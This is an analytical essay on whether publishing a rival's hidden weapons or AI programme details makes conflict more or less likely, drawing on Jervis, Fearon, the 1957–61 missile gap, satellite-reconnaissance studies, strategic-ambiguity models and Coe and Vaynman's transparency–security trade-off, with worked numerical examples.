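# Does exposing a rival's weapons or AI programme make conflict less likely or more likely?

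## What counts as exposure, and what would count as a more stable rivalry?

Rival states hide much of what they build. Spies, satellites, journalists, private researchers and sometimes the owners themselves expose part of it, usually without any agreement between the governments concerned, and with widely varying results. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than many people in Washington had feared, and alarm over a "missile gap" subsided. In 2021 independent analysts using commercial satellite images found more than 200 new missile silos under construction in north-western China, and American advocates of a stronger nuclear force soon cited the pictures. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments guard the details of their most advanced systems and outsiders publish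 what they can find out.

Unilateral exposure means making facts about a programme known without an agreement between the rivals, whether the owner, a rival state or a third party does it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review* on how new technology affects arms control, distinguishes it from treaty inspection by consent. A satellite can photograph a base without the owner's permission, but an inspector needs permission to enter. The owner can therefore negotiate what inspectors will see and ask for the same access in return. A treaty also sets a limit, so a count can show whether the owner is complying. No agreement set a permitted number of Chinese silos, so people looking at pictures of them had to decide for themselves how many would be alarming.

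The boundary is not always clear. States can check a treaty with satellite images they would collect anyway, as the article points out. Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, also counts declared steps that one state takes alone, without a treaty, as arms control if they aim at cooperation. By this definition, a government practises arms control when it publishes the size of its own arsenal in the hope that its rival will follow, but a leaker who publishes the same number does not.

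### Who exposes, and what

Owners, rival governments and outsiders expose weapons and AI programmes for different reasons, and audiences believe them to different degrees. An owner may publish figures to reassure a rival or to frighten it. A rival government may release intelligence to win over allies or a reluctant legislature, and it can choose when to do so. Independent analysts, companies and leakers may have no stake in the rivalry, but they often cannot judge what harm a detail will do, and governments cannot rely on them to stay silent in exchange for a concession.

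The content of an exposure matters as much as its source. An exposure may show that a programme exists, where it is, how large it is, how well the weapons work, where they are vulnerable, or what the owner means to do with them. For an AI programme, the corresponding facts might be that an unreleased model exists, where a data centre is, how many specialised chips it holds, how well the model performs on tests, where its security is weak, and what the developer plans to do. A satellite photograph is usually good evidence of location and number but poor evidence of intent, which is often what the rival most wants to know.

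### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of why intent is so hard to read. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer leave other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

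Governments make the dilemma worse when they misread a rival's reaction. A government that is sure of its own peaceful aims tends to assume its rival is sure of them too. When the rival objects, or arms in response, the government concludes that the rival is planning aggression, since an innocent state would have nothing to fear. Jervis's example is the American secretary of state Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming to be the target of the NATO treaty should remember the biblical guilty who "flee when no man pursueth".

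Arming also means something different to a state that wants security than to one that wants conquest, so exposure can calm a rivalry only to the extent that fear is driving it. In Jervis's example, France in the 1930s would not have needed tanks if Germany had not acquired them, but Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because they offered the only chance of breaking through the French lines. Proof that Germany had no tanks could therefore have let France save its money. Learning that France had none would have left Germany's motive for building them intact and might have encouraged it to attack.

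Jervis thought inspection could ease the security dilemma when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, because inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers. He added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful. Exposing a rival's programme without its consent could give some of the same warning, but the rival would not have shown goodwill by letting inspectors in.

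Jervis argues that how much an observer can learn about a rival's intent from its weapons depends on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Fortifications and fixed guns cannot occupy territory, so others can recognise a state that relies on them as content with what it has, and they get early notice if it starts to buy something else. Neville Chamberlain reasoned this way in January 1939, when he told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully and asked why it wanted more armaments. Many weapons do not allow this inference. Land-based intercontinental missiles can retaliate against cities or strike the other side's missiles first, so a cautious state and an aggressive one may both want a great many, and a photograph of a missile field reveals little about its purpose.

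Larsen writes that governments tend to fill that gap by reading new information about a rival's forces in the worst light, because trust is often absent. A related habit is worst-case planning, which means preparing for the strongest force a rival might plausibly have rather than the one it most likely has. Larsen states his claim as a general rule and does not test it. If it always held, exposure could never reassure anyone, but the end of the missile-gap scare suggests that it has exceptions.

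### Hidden facts as a cause of war

Jervis explains why states arm against each other. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, objected that this does not explain why they fight, since war is costly and both sides would do better to settle on the terms a war would probably produce. He imagines two states dividing $100, each of which loses $20 if they fight. If both put their chances of winning at one half, fighting is worth $30 to each, and any division that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war. If each is certain it will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. With these losses, a deal becomes impossible once their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 1.4. Fearon argues that states can reach such incompatible estimates because each government has private information about its forces, plans and willingness to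 fight. They could share this information, but each has reasons to misrepresent it, by exaggerating its strength to win concessions or hiding it to keep the advantage of surprise, so neither can take the other's word.

For example, Germany discounted a Russian warning in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

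The main theoretical argument for unilateral exposure is that it can reveal private information without requiring anybody to be honest. A photograph that the owner did not choose to release attracts much less suspicion than the owner's own statements. Some suspicion remains, because a rival government has motives for inflating a threat, and an owner who knows when satellites pass can arrange what they photograph.

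Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows a harder problem, which is that exposing a country's military strength can also reduce it. Russian leaders thought that they would almost certainly win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians, Fearon writes, think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had done so too, so Japan had a reason to correct the Russian error. It could not, because the Russians had no grounds to believe a Japanese boast, and because explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely. An outsider who published the facts in 1903 might have convinced the Russians, but would still have reduced Japan's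 military advantage.

*War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 reply to Fearon, accepts his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens the outbreak of war in any single case to a coin toss. If that is right, one rivalry that stayed peaceful after an exposure is weak evidence that the exposure kept the peace. Fearon also describes a second route to war, the commitment problem, which operates even when both sides know everything. Two gunslingers may both prefer to live in peace, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back, and more information would not change that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that commitment problems are the larger danger as one state approaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The essay applies Fearon's theory without testing it, but if its argument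 is right, openness about AI progress would address the smaller part of the risk.

### Private and common knowledge

Governments often know a fact well before the public does, but publishing it can still change how they deal with each other. Suppose one government's satellites have photographed a rival's new missile base, and the rival may suspect this without being sure. Then a newspaper prints similar pictures. The government has learned nothing new about the base, but the rival now knows that the secret is out, the government knows that the rival knows, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge. The rival can no longer bluff about the base or rely on its being hidden, and it may move the missiles. Legislators and allies have also seen the pictures, and they can ask what the government intends to do.

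That last change can make conflict less likely or more likely. Fearon lists, among the things that make a leader's threats believable, the prospect that the leader would suffer politically at home for abandoning a public position. Publicity may therefore reduce a rival's doubts about how a government will respond, but it may also commit the government to a response it would have avoided if the matter had stayed private.

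Fearon also cites the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that two fully rational parties cannot have common knowledge both that they are rational and that they hold different estimates of an uncertain event, such as who would win a war. On an optimistic reading, bringing a disagreement about relative strength fully into the open should begin to resolve it. But real governments are not fully rational, and Fearon grants that military analysts with identical information may reach different conclusions simply because war is complicated.

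### Measures of stability

"Stability" has no agreed meaning, and a Carnegie Endowment essay (2013) notes that people who want to redefine the term have never settled on one definition. The essay cites Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the New START nuclear treaty talks and distinguished three broad uses of the term. The narrowest combines crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, with arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up a nuclear force. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, uses the same pair as its baseline, so the terms are at least used in both of the largest nuclear powers.

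The ideas of crisis stability and arms-race stability extend to other weapons. Crisis stability is the absence of strong incentives to strike first in a confrontation. Fink (2019) describes a crisis as a state between peace and war, in which seemingly routine military preparations can undercut the diplomacy meant to end it. Arms-race stability is the absence of strong incentives to build more or faster because of what a rival is building. According to Jervis, arms races depend mostly on whether a dollar of defence can offset a dollar of attacking forces, while the temptation to strike first depends on whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to attack or to wait.

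An AI rivalry needs a further measure of stability, because a race to develop AI can do damage even if nobody attacks anybody. Pressure from a competitor may lead developers to test a system less, secure it less well and release it sooner. If an exposure makes developers give up more safety for speed, it makes the rivalry more dangerous, regardless of its effect on the number of chips or the chance of war.

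A single exposure can improve arms-race stability and worsen crisis stability. Suppose a government believes its rival has between 50 and 200 missiles and plans for 200. A satellite image then reveals 60, in fixed positions, and good evidence rules out others. The government can now plan for 60, which improves arms-race stability. But the image also shows where the missiles are. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* makes this point about military bases, whose locations are as useful to a target planner as to a treaty inspector. If the missiles cannot move or survive a hit, the government has a new reason to strike first in a crisis, and the rival has a new reason to launch before it loses them, so crisis stability worsens. If the image had shown the number of missiles but not their locations, arms-race stability would have improved without this harm to crisis stability.

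Four claims about exposure come out of these arguments, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Exposure reassures. A rival that had planned for the worst should cut or slow its plans once it learns the facts.
- Exposure aids attack. An attacker should gain something usable that its own intelligence services had not already provided.
- Exposure provokes buildups. A rival should build more than it would have built on the strength of what it already knew in secret.
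- Exposure hardens secrecy. The owner should respond by burying, moving or disguising the programme, or by closing off access that it used to allow, when it might instead have stopped the work.

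## Can better information calm worst-case fears?

The truth about a rival's forces can reassure a government only if it is less threatening than what the government had planned for. Suppose a rival is equally likely to have 50, 100 or 300 missiles. A government that plans for the worst case builds enough to counter 300, while one that plans for the average builds enough to counter 150. When the true number is revealed, both adjust to it.

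| Rival's true force | Worst-case planner, before and after | Average planner, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300, then 50 | 150, then 50 |
| 100 | 300, then 100 | 150, then 100 |
| 300 | 300, then 300 | 150, then 300 |
| Average of the three | 300, then 150 | 150, then 150 |

After exposure, the worst-case planner builds half as much on average, although in one case in three the fear was right and its plans don't change. The average planner builds the same amount on average as before, because it cuts its plans in two cases and doubles them in the third, and these changes cancel out. This would happen with any other set of numbers too, since an average already weights each possible truth by its probability. Real governments probably fall somewhere between the two planners. One that plans against 225 missiles would build 75 fewer on average once it knew the truth. The size of the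 reduction depends on how far above the average the government had planned out of caution.

Incomplete information can raise estimates of a rival's strength. Suppose two planners think a rival is equally likely to have 50, 100 or 300 missiles, and then photographs of part of the country show 100. This rules out 50, but the rival may still have 300. The planner who prepares for the worst case still prepares for 300. The planner who prepares for the average raises the estimate from 150 to 200, if 100 and 300 remain equally likely. To reassure either of them, somebody has to search enough of the country to show that the other 200 missiles do not exist, which is much harder than finding the first 100.

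### The missile gap

American fears about Soviet missiles between 1957 and 1961 are the best-known case of a threat turning out smaller than forecast. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in the summer of 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then claimed to be producing missiles "like sausages", according to Military Wiki, a volunteer-edited reference site. Senator John F. Kennedy thought the United States was losing the missile race and blamed complacency and budget cuts.

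The "missile gap" was mostly a forecast. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that it came from comparing the missiles the United States planned to build with estimates of what the Soviet Union would have later. Those estimates rose quickly. An August 1958 revision, recorded in the CIA's review of its own forecasts (1959), projected 500 operational Soviet ICBMs probably in 1962 and possibly in 1961. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) accepts that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that Soviet successes made on everyone involved, including the estimators, and the public comparisons of forecasts of Soviet forces with American plans.

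The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces the conclusions of an August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies. The agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing ICBMs, and they could not positively identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range. They based their forecast instead on Soviet strategic ideas, Soviet production habits and their sense of the programme's pace. They also tried to calculate how many missiles Moscow would need to destroy American bomber bases, but small changes in the assumptions changed the answer too much for them to rely on it.

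The agencies therefore drew up three possible Soviet programmes, with 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963, and disagreed about which was most accurate. Air Force intelligence chose the largest. Its chief believed that Soviet leaders wanted enough superiority to impose their will on the United States or destroy it. The Army and Navy chose the smallest. The Army's intelligence chief argued that much of the evidence was negative, because analysts had looked for signs of deployment and failed to find them. He said that dismissing this evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

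American analysts expected Soviet planners to be cautious too. In the February 1960 estimate (CIA, 1960), they assumed that the planners lacked explicit information about American programmes but could learn a good deal from open sources. They still expected the planners to make conservative assumptions because the calculation was so vital, and therefore to want more missiles than a neutral reading of the facts would require.

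Better information about Soviet bombers had already reached the White House, but it had little effect elsewhere. *Cold War in Space*, a history of American reconnaissance satellites, reports that in 1956 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had about 100 modern M-4 long-range bombers (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023). U-2 spy planes photographed the main Soviet strategic airfields, and the pictures showed no M-4s. President Eisenhower could not publish the pictures because the flights violated Soviet airspace. Members of Congress distrusted the CIA's figures because they could not learn the source, and they kept defence budgets high.

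The U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended when Soviet missiles shot one down on 1 May 1960. The replacement was Corona, a secret satellite programme that the CIA disguised as a scientific project called Discoverer. Each satellite photographed the ground and sent the film back in a capsule, which an aircraft caught as it parachuted down. The first twelve missions failed, but in August 1960 a capsule brought back photographs of the Soviet Union.

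Muszyński-Sulima writes that the estimate of Soviet ICBMs fell to between 10 and 25 a month later, but the declassified estimates show that it took another year. In June 1961 the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 operational launchers. A memorandum from later that summer, published by the State Department, reports that current opinion ranged from "a few" to 125 and describes the June figure as probably too high. The estimate fell sharply in September 1961, in the document the State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The table compares that estimate with the 1960 forecasts, using the figures for 1961 from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

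| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The agencies reached the lower estimate after identifying five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected, and finding that many places they had suspected were empty. They knew what to look for because launch facilities at the test range closely resembled those in the field. They believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. The low end of the estimate, 10, assumed that the Soviet Union could fire only a token salvo, and the high end, 25, allowed for a few complexes that nobody had spotted. The agencies' explanation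 for the small number was that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and that Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few while they developed a better one.

Satellites were only partly responsible for closing the information gap. In an essay on the episode, the CIA (1975) also credited clandestine and communications intelligence. The new evidence did not persuade everyone. The Air Force had seen the same material as the other agencies but still expected more than twice as many launchers in 1963 as they did.

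The evidence was also less comforting for America's allies than for the United States. The September estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. The agencies also concluded that Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than the agencies had previously thought. For the West German and French governments, this was close to the case in the third row of the first table, where exposure confirms the fear.

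### What Washington built afterwards

If the United States had been planning against an exaggerated threat, the new figures should have led it to build less. Muszyński-Sulima argues that they did. He points out that American defence spending fell as a share of the economy from about 1962 until the country's growing involvement in Vietnam in 1965, and that the number of strategic weapons in service began to fall. By his own figures, however, the total fell between 1964 and 1965 only because the number of bombers dropped from 1,100 to 800, while the number of ICBMs rose from 860 to 935.

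This is weak evidence of restraint in the area where the scare had been greatest. In October 1964 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had at most 197 missiles that could reach the United States, less than a quarter of the American force, yet American ICBM numbers continued to rise. The fall in spending as a share of the economy is also hard to interpret, because the share falls whenever the economy grows faster than spending. The United States might have built even more if it had kept expecting 400 or 700 Soviet launchers in 1963, but we cannot tell from the record.

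The effect may have been limited partly because American planners were looking several years ahead. In September 1961 the agencies thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, once its new missile was ready. A count of existing missiles could not remove that worry, though the agencies expected to detect construction on that scale before the missiles were ready to fire.

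Reassurance seems to have worked better during a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, cloud prevented a Corona satellite from photographing the island, but the programme's pictures of Eastern Europe were useful. Muszyński-Sulima, following the historian Ernest May, writes that Kennedy's advisers saw some Warsaw Pact forces raising their readiness without making large preparations. Kennedy could therefore judge that Moscow was not getting ready for a major war. His advisers needed to know what Soviet forces were doing that week, which recent photographs could show, and did not have to guess at production rates in 1965.

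The people reassured all had access to secret intelligence. The September estimate was Top Secret, and the public learned of the American lead mainly from officials, including the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, in a speech that October. The missile gap is therefore evidence of how better information affected people inside one government, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened if a newspaper had printed the photographs.

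### Satellites and serious disputes

The missile gap concerned a single rivalry, but Early and Gartzke (2021) studied many. In *Spying from Space*, they examined pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to see whether owning reconnaissance satellites affected the likelihood of militarised disputes with high casualties. Such disputes were less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. The pattern was statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but significance does not measure how many disputes the satellites prevented.

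Early and Gartzke base their explanation on the fact that satellites work even when the target knows about them. A government can arrest a spy it discovers or close the hole behind a computer intrusion, but it can do little about a satellite without risking a war. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they argue that a would-be attacker therefore knows in advance that it has probably lost the advantage of surprise. They add that satellites also help attackers, but because everybody knows this, the weaker side tends to make concessions before any fighting starts. If they are right, some of the peace in their data may come from weaker states giving in.

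Satellite owners have also mostly been large, rich and technically advanced, and several have nuclear weapons. Any of these traits might discourage attack. Early and Gartzke report that the result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. That removes some of the obvious alternative explanations, but statistical controls can only account for differences that researchers can measure. A state that can put a camera into orbit can usually also build long-range missiles, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate. A state that expects conflict also has more reason to buy satellites, which could bias the result in the other direction and make satellites look less useful than they are.

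The study is also mainly about governments watching each other rather than about published images. Most of the pictures stayed secret, and only the last decade of the data covers a period when anyone could buy high-quality images. A defence ministry with its own satellite can choose where to look and see the results quickly, whereas a newspaper reader sees one picture that someone else selected. Early and Gartzke expect from their theory that commercial images will reduce major wars further, but their data could barely test this prediction.

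Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 went against that prediction. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian build-up, and the American and British governments publicly predicted how and when Russia would attack. In an article for the news service 360info, Early and Gartzke acknowledge that this did not deter Russia. Putin did little to hide that he might invade and used the threat to press demands on NATO, so many observers thought he was bluffing. Early and Gartzke call this an occasional failure of a generally effective deterrent, and credit the images with helping Ukraine's defence and hastening sanctions. One war does not refute a statistical tendency, but the images did not settle whether Putin intended to invade.

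### When doubt protects a weak state

So far we have assumed that the rival's force is fixed, but a state that expects its weapons to be discovered may build a different force. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) use a game-theory model in which a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that may or may not have acquired them. The small power can let inspectors reveal the truth or keep everyone guessing. They call the second choice strategic ambiguity and show that it can take the place of actual weapons.

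The big power in the model is one of three types, and the small power does not know which. A dove does not want to attack, a hawk does, and an opportunist would attack an unarmed state but not an armed one. In an example with invented numbers, the chances are 40% for a dove, 40% for an opportunist and 20% for a hawk. An attack lowers the small power's payoff by 11 if it is unarmed and by 1 if it has the weapons. A weapons programme lowers its payoff by 2.5 and succeeds half the time.

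If the truth always comes out, opportunists and hawks both attack an unarmed state, so a small power that stays unarmed has a 60% chance of losing 11, for an average loss of 6.6. Trying to arm lowers the average loss to 5.9: 2.5 for the programme, half of 6.6 for the 50% chance that it fails, and half of 0.2 for the 50% chance that it succeeds and only a hawk attacks. The small power therefore tries to arm, and succeeds half the time.

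If the truth stays hidden, an attack is equally likely whether or not the small power has weapons. The weapons would reduce its losses in an attack by 10, and the programme works half the time, so spending 2.5 on it is worthwhile only if the chance of attack is above 50%. If the big power were sure that the small one would try to build weapons, many opportunists would hold back, the chance of attack could fall below 50%, and trying would not be worthwhile. If it were sure that the small power would not try, more opportunists would attack and trying would be worthwhile again. The small power therefore tries some of the time. For one plausible set of costs to the big power, the chance that the weapons exist falls from 50% to 30%.

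Baliga and Sjöström also explain why a state that has acquired weapons might hide them rather than display them to deter an attack. In their model, a big power worries that a small power's leader may be reckless enough to share weapons with terrorists. If the big power takes an open display as a sign of such a leader, the display can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. They quote a North Korean vice foreign minister who told visiting American scientists that a report of existing weapons might cause the United States to act against his country. Their example of a state without weapons is Iraq in the late 1990s. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that he had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought that doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The 2003 invasion showed that this policy is weak against an opponent that is prepared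 to attack anyway.

Ambiguity does not always help. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not try to build them even if the big power could see them, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are so cheap that the small power will try in either case, secrecy only hides the result, and an opportunist would prefer to know. Between these extremes, doves and hawks both prefer ambiguity, since neither would change its decision after an inspection and both want the small power to have fewer weapons. In one version of the game, where the big power can speak first, only opportunists who are moderately inclined to attack demand inspections. The small power therefore takes such a demand as a sign that it may be facing a state that would exploit weakness, and it tries harder to arm.

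An outsider can reveal what weapons a small power has without its consent. A published report that a state lacks the weapons its enemies suspect would remove the doubt that protects it and could give it a reason to build them. The Soviet Union after 1961 loosely resembles this case, because the collapse of the missile gap showed that its ICBM force was small, and the force then grew. However, American analysts had expected that growth before the American lead became public, and the Soviet Union was hardly a small power. The model also assumes perfect inspectors and a single decision to attack, so it fits a threatened regional state better than two superpowers that watch each other for decades.

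A state may also face enemies who would react to the truth in opposite ways. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* (Hummel, 2015), one adversary is inclined to attack a weak state and another to strike pre-emptively at a state that is becoming strong, so whatever the state reveals may provoke one of them. Hummel finds that staying ambiguous can be the state's best choice, depending on how aggressive the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

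### Why rivals keep each other guessing

Fearon's account of war assumes that governments already know things their rivals do not. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) ask where this private information comes from. In their model, two states start with no secrets. Each chooses how much to arm, then they bargain, and war follows if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, states have incentives to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though the uncertainty creates a risk of war.

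If two rivals each knew exactly how strong the other was and always reached a settlement, neither would ever use its weapons. Each would then be tempted to save money by secretly building fewer than the other believed. The other would come to suspect this, and the certainty would break down. On this view, a satellite photograph removes uncertainty only for a time, because the state whose weapons it shows still has the same reasons to create new uncertainty. By the same reasoning, a state would probably not readily match a rival's openness just because openness would make both safer.

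In 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other complete plans of their military installations and allow flights over them. Khrushchev refused. According to Muszyński-Sulima, he did so because Soviet spies already had good access to American institutions, so an equal exchange would have helped Washington more. Moscow also objected at first to American reconnaissance satellites, but it stopped protesting in 1963, when it launched one of its own and could gain from the openness as well.

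Other theorists are more hopeful about transparency. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, model a state deciding whether to arm fast enough to shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the decision perfectly, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and finish before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone.

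This seems to contradict Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a small power arms more when others can see the result. But the models differ in what becomes visible and what the stronger state wants. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival can see the decision to arm and respond before the weapons exist. In Baliga and Sjöström's, the big power can see only whether the programme has succeeded, and it may attack a state simply for being weak. Early evidence that a state has begun to build weapons is therefore more likely to keep the peace if the stronger side would leave an unarmed state alone. Proof that a state has no weapons is more dangerous if the stronger side is looking for a weak state to attack.

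## When does published information help an attacker?

A state looking for a weak rival to attack can learn from published facts who is weak and where to strike. Inspectors checking a base for banned missiles create the same danger, because they also see other things, such as guard posts and fuel tanks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off: information that shows whether a state is arming can also make that state easier to attack or outcompete. They write about inspections that both sides accept, but their model also helps explain how publishing facts without permission can do harm.

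### Why states refuse inspectors

Arming is expensive, so two rivals should both gain by agreeing not to do it. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely give inspectors enough access to prove they are keeping such an agreement. The usual explanation for rivals' failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman find that explanation incomplete because inspections could show that a state is not cheating.

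The model has an arming state, which may build new weapons, and a monitoring state, which watches it. In each period the monitoring state can offer a division of what they are disputing or take costly action, such as war, sanctions or a build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, accept the offer and invest in weapons. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. If it fails, the monitoring state may still detect the attempt, and inspectors make detection more likely.

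Without a deal, the arming state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it doesn't need to hide this, since its rival already expects it to arm. It keeps inspectors out because admitting them would leave it weaker in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a state is hiding something forbidden.

The two states may manage without inspectors if the monitoring state's spies and satellites are good enough. The arming state promises not to arm and receives a more generous share in return. This deal can work if

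δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The left side is what the arming state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the value of a gain next period compared with the same gain now.
- λ is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapons.
- τc is the chance that the monitoring state detects a failed attempt without inspectors.
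- S is the value the two states save by having a deal, and so the largest reward available for keeping it.
- k is the cost of one period of investment.
- W is what the arming state expects from a conflict once it has the new weapons.
- V is what it gets if its rival catches it and the deal ends.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ is 0.95, an investment costs 0.05, and it works one time in ten. The disputed goods are worth 1 per period, or 20 in total after discounting future periods. A conflict would destroy 2 of this, leaving the monitoring state with 12 and the arming state with 6, so a deal saves S = 2. With its new weapons, the arming state would expect 14 from a conflict instead of 6, so W − V = 8.

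The expected gain from cheating is then −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.71. If the monitoring state detects 20% of failed attempts, the probability that it discovers cheating is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.28 × 2 = 0.53. The gain exceeds the loss, so the deal fails. A deal becomes possible only when the detection rate reaches about 0.30. A faster programme needs much closer monitoring. If investment worked one time in five, the required rate would be 0.72.

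Inspectors could make up the shortfall. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. When inspections do reveal something useful, the deal must also meet a security condition:

1 + δA − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here A is what the monitoring state expects from a conflict with a rival that has let inspectors in. Once the inspectors have reported, the monitoring state may prefer to attack, and the arming state may prefer to shut the inspectors out and start arming. A deal has to offer each state at least as much as it could get by doing so. In the example, this is possible only if A is at most about 13.25. A starts at 12, so inspections can improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict by about a tenth before a deal becomes impossible.

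| Military value of what inspectors see | Conflict is worth, to the monitoring state | Conflict is worth, to the arming state | Detection rate needed | Can a deal work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Modest | 12.5 | 5.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Large | 14 | 4 | 0.42 | No |

In the last row, the deal fails even if inspectors would catch every attempt to arm. The required detection rate also rises as inspections reveal more, because a state weakened by this exposure gains more from new weapons.

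How much inspectors give away depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, and they produce material slowly, so inspectors can watch them without touring military bases. Bomb assembly is quick, needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many bases. Inspections give away less in a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and a free press has already reported much of what inspectors would find.

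### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but American intelligence could not confirm this from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept most of its biological programme hidden until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

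Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

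In Baliga and Sjöström's account, by contrast, Saddam used doubt about his weapons to protect himself. Coe and Vaynman reject the common version of this view, in which he was trying to deter Iran, and follow the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found ample evidence against it. The disagreement matters for unilateral exposure, because an outsider who proved that Iraq had no such weapons would have endangered Saddam if he feared looking weak, but helped him if he feared a coup, provided that the proof did not also show plotters how his guards worked.

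Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This assumes that Washington was fighting mainly over weapons. A government that was already trying to bring Saddam down might have invaded even if it had known he had disarmed.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship soon, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers, so limits on air and land forces would have needed intrusive checks. The Allies had shown in Germany after 1919 that such checks could work.

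Britain refused them because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried less that Germany would attack than that France would lose confidence in Britain's promise to defend it. The United States did not want Japan to learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. Published information can therefore do harm by discouraging an ally as well as by guiding an enemy.

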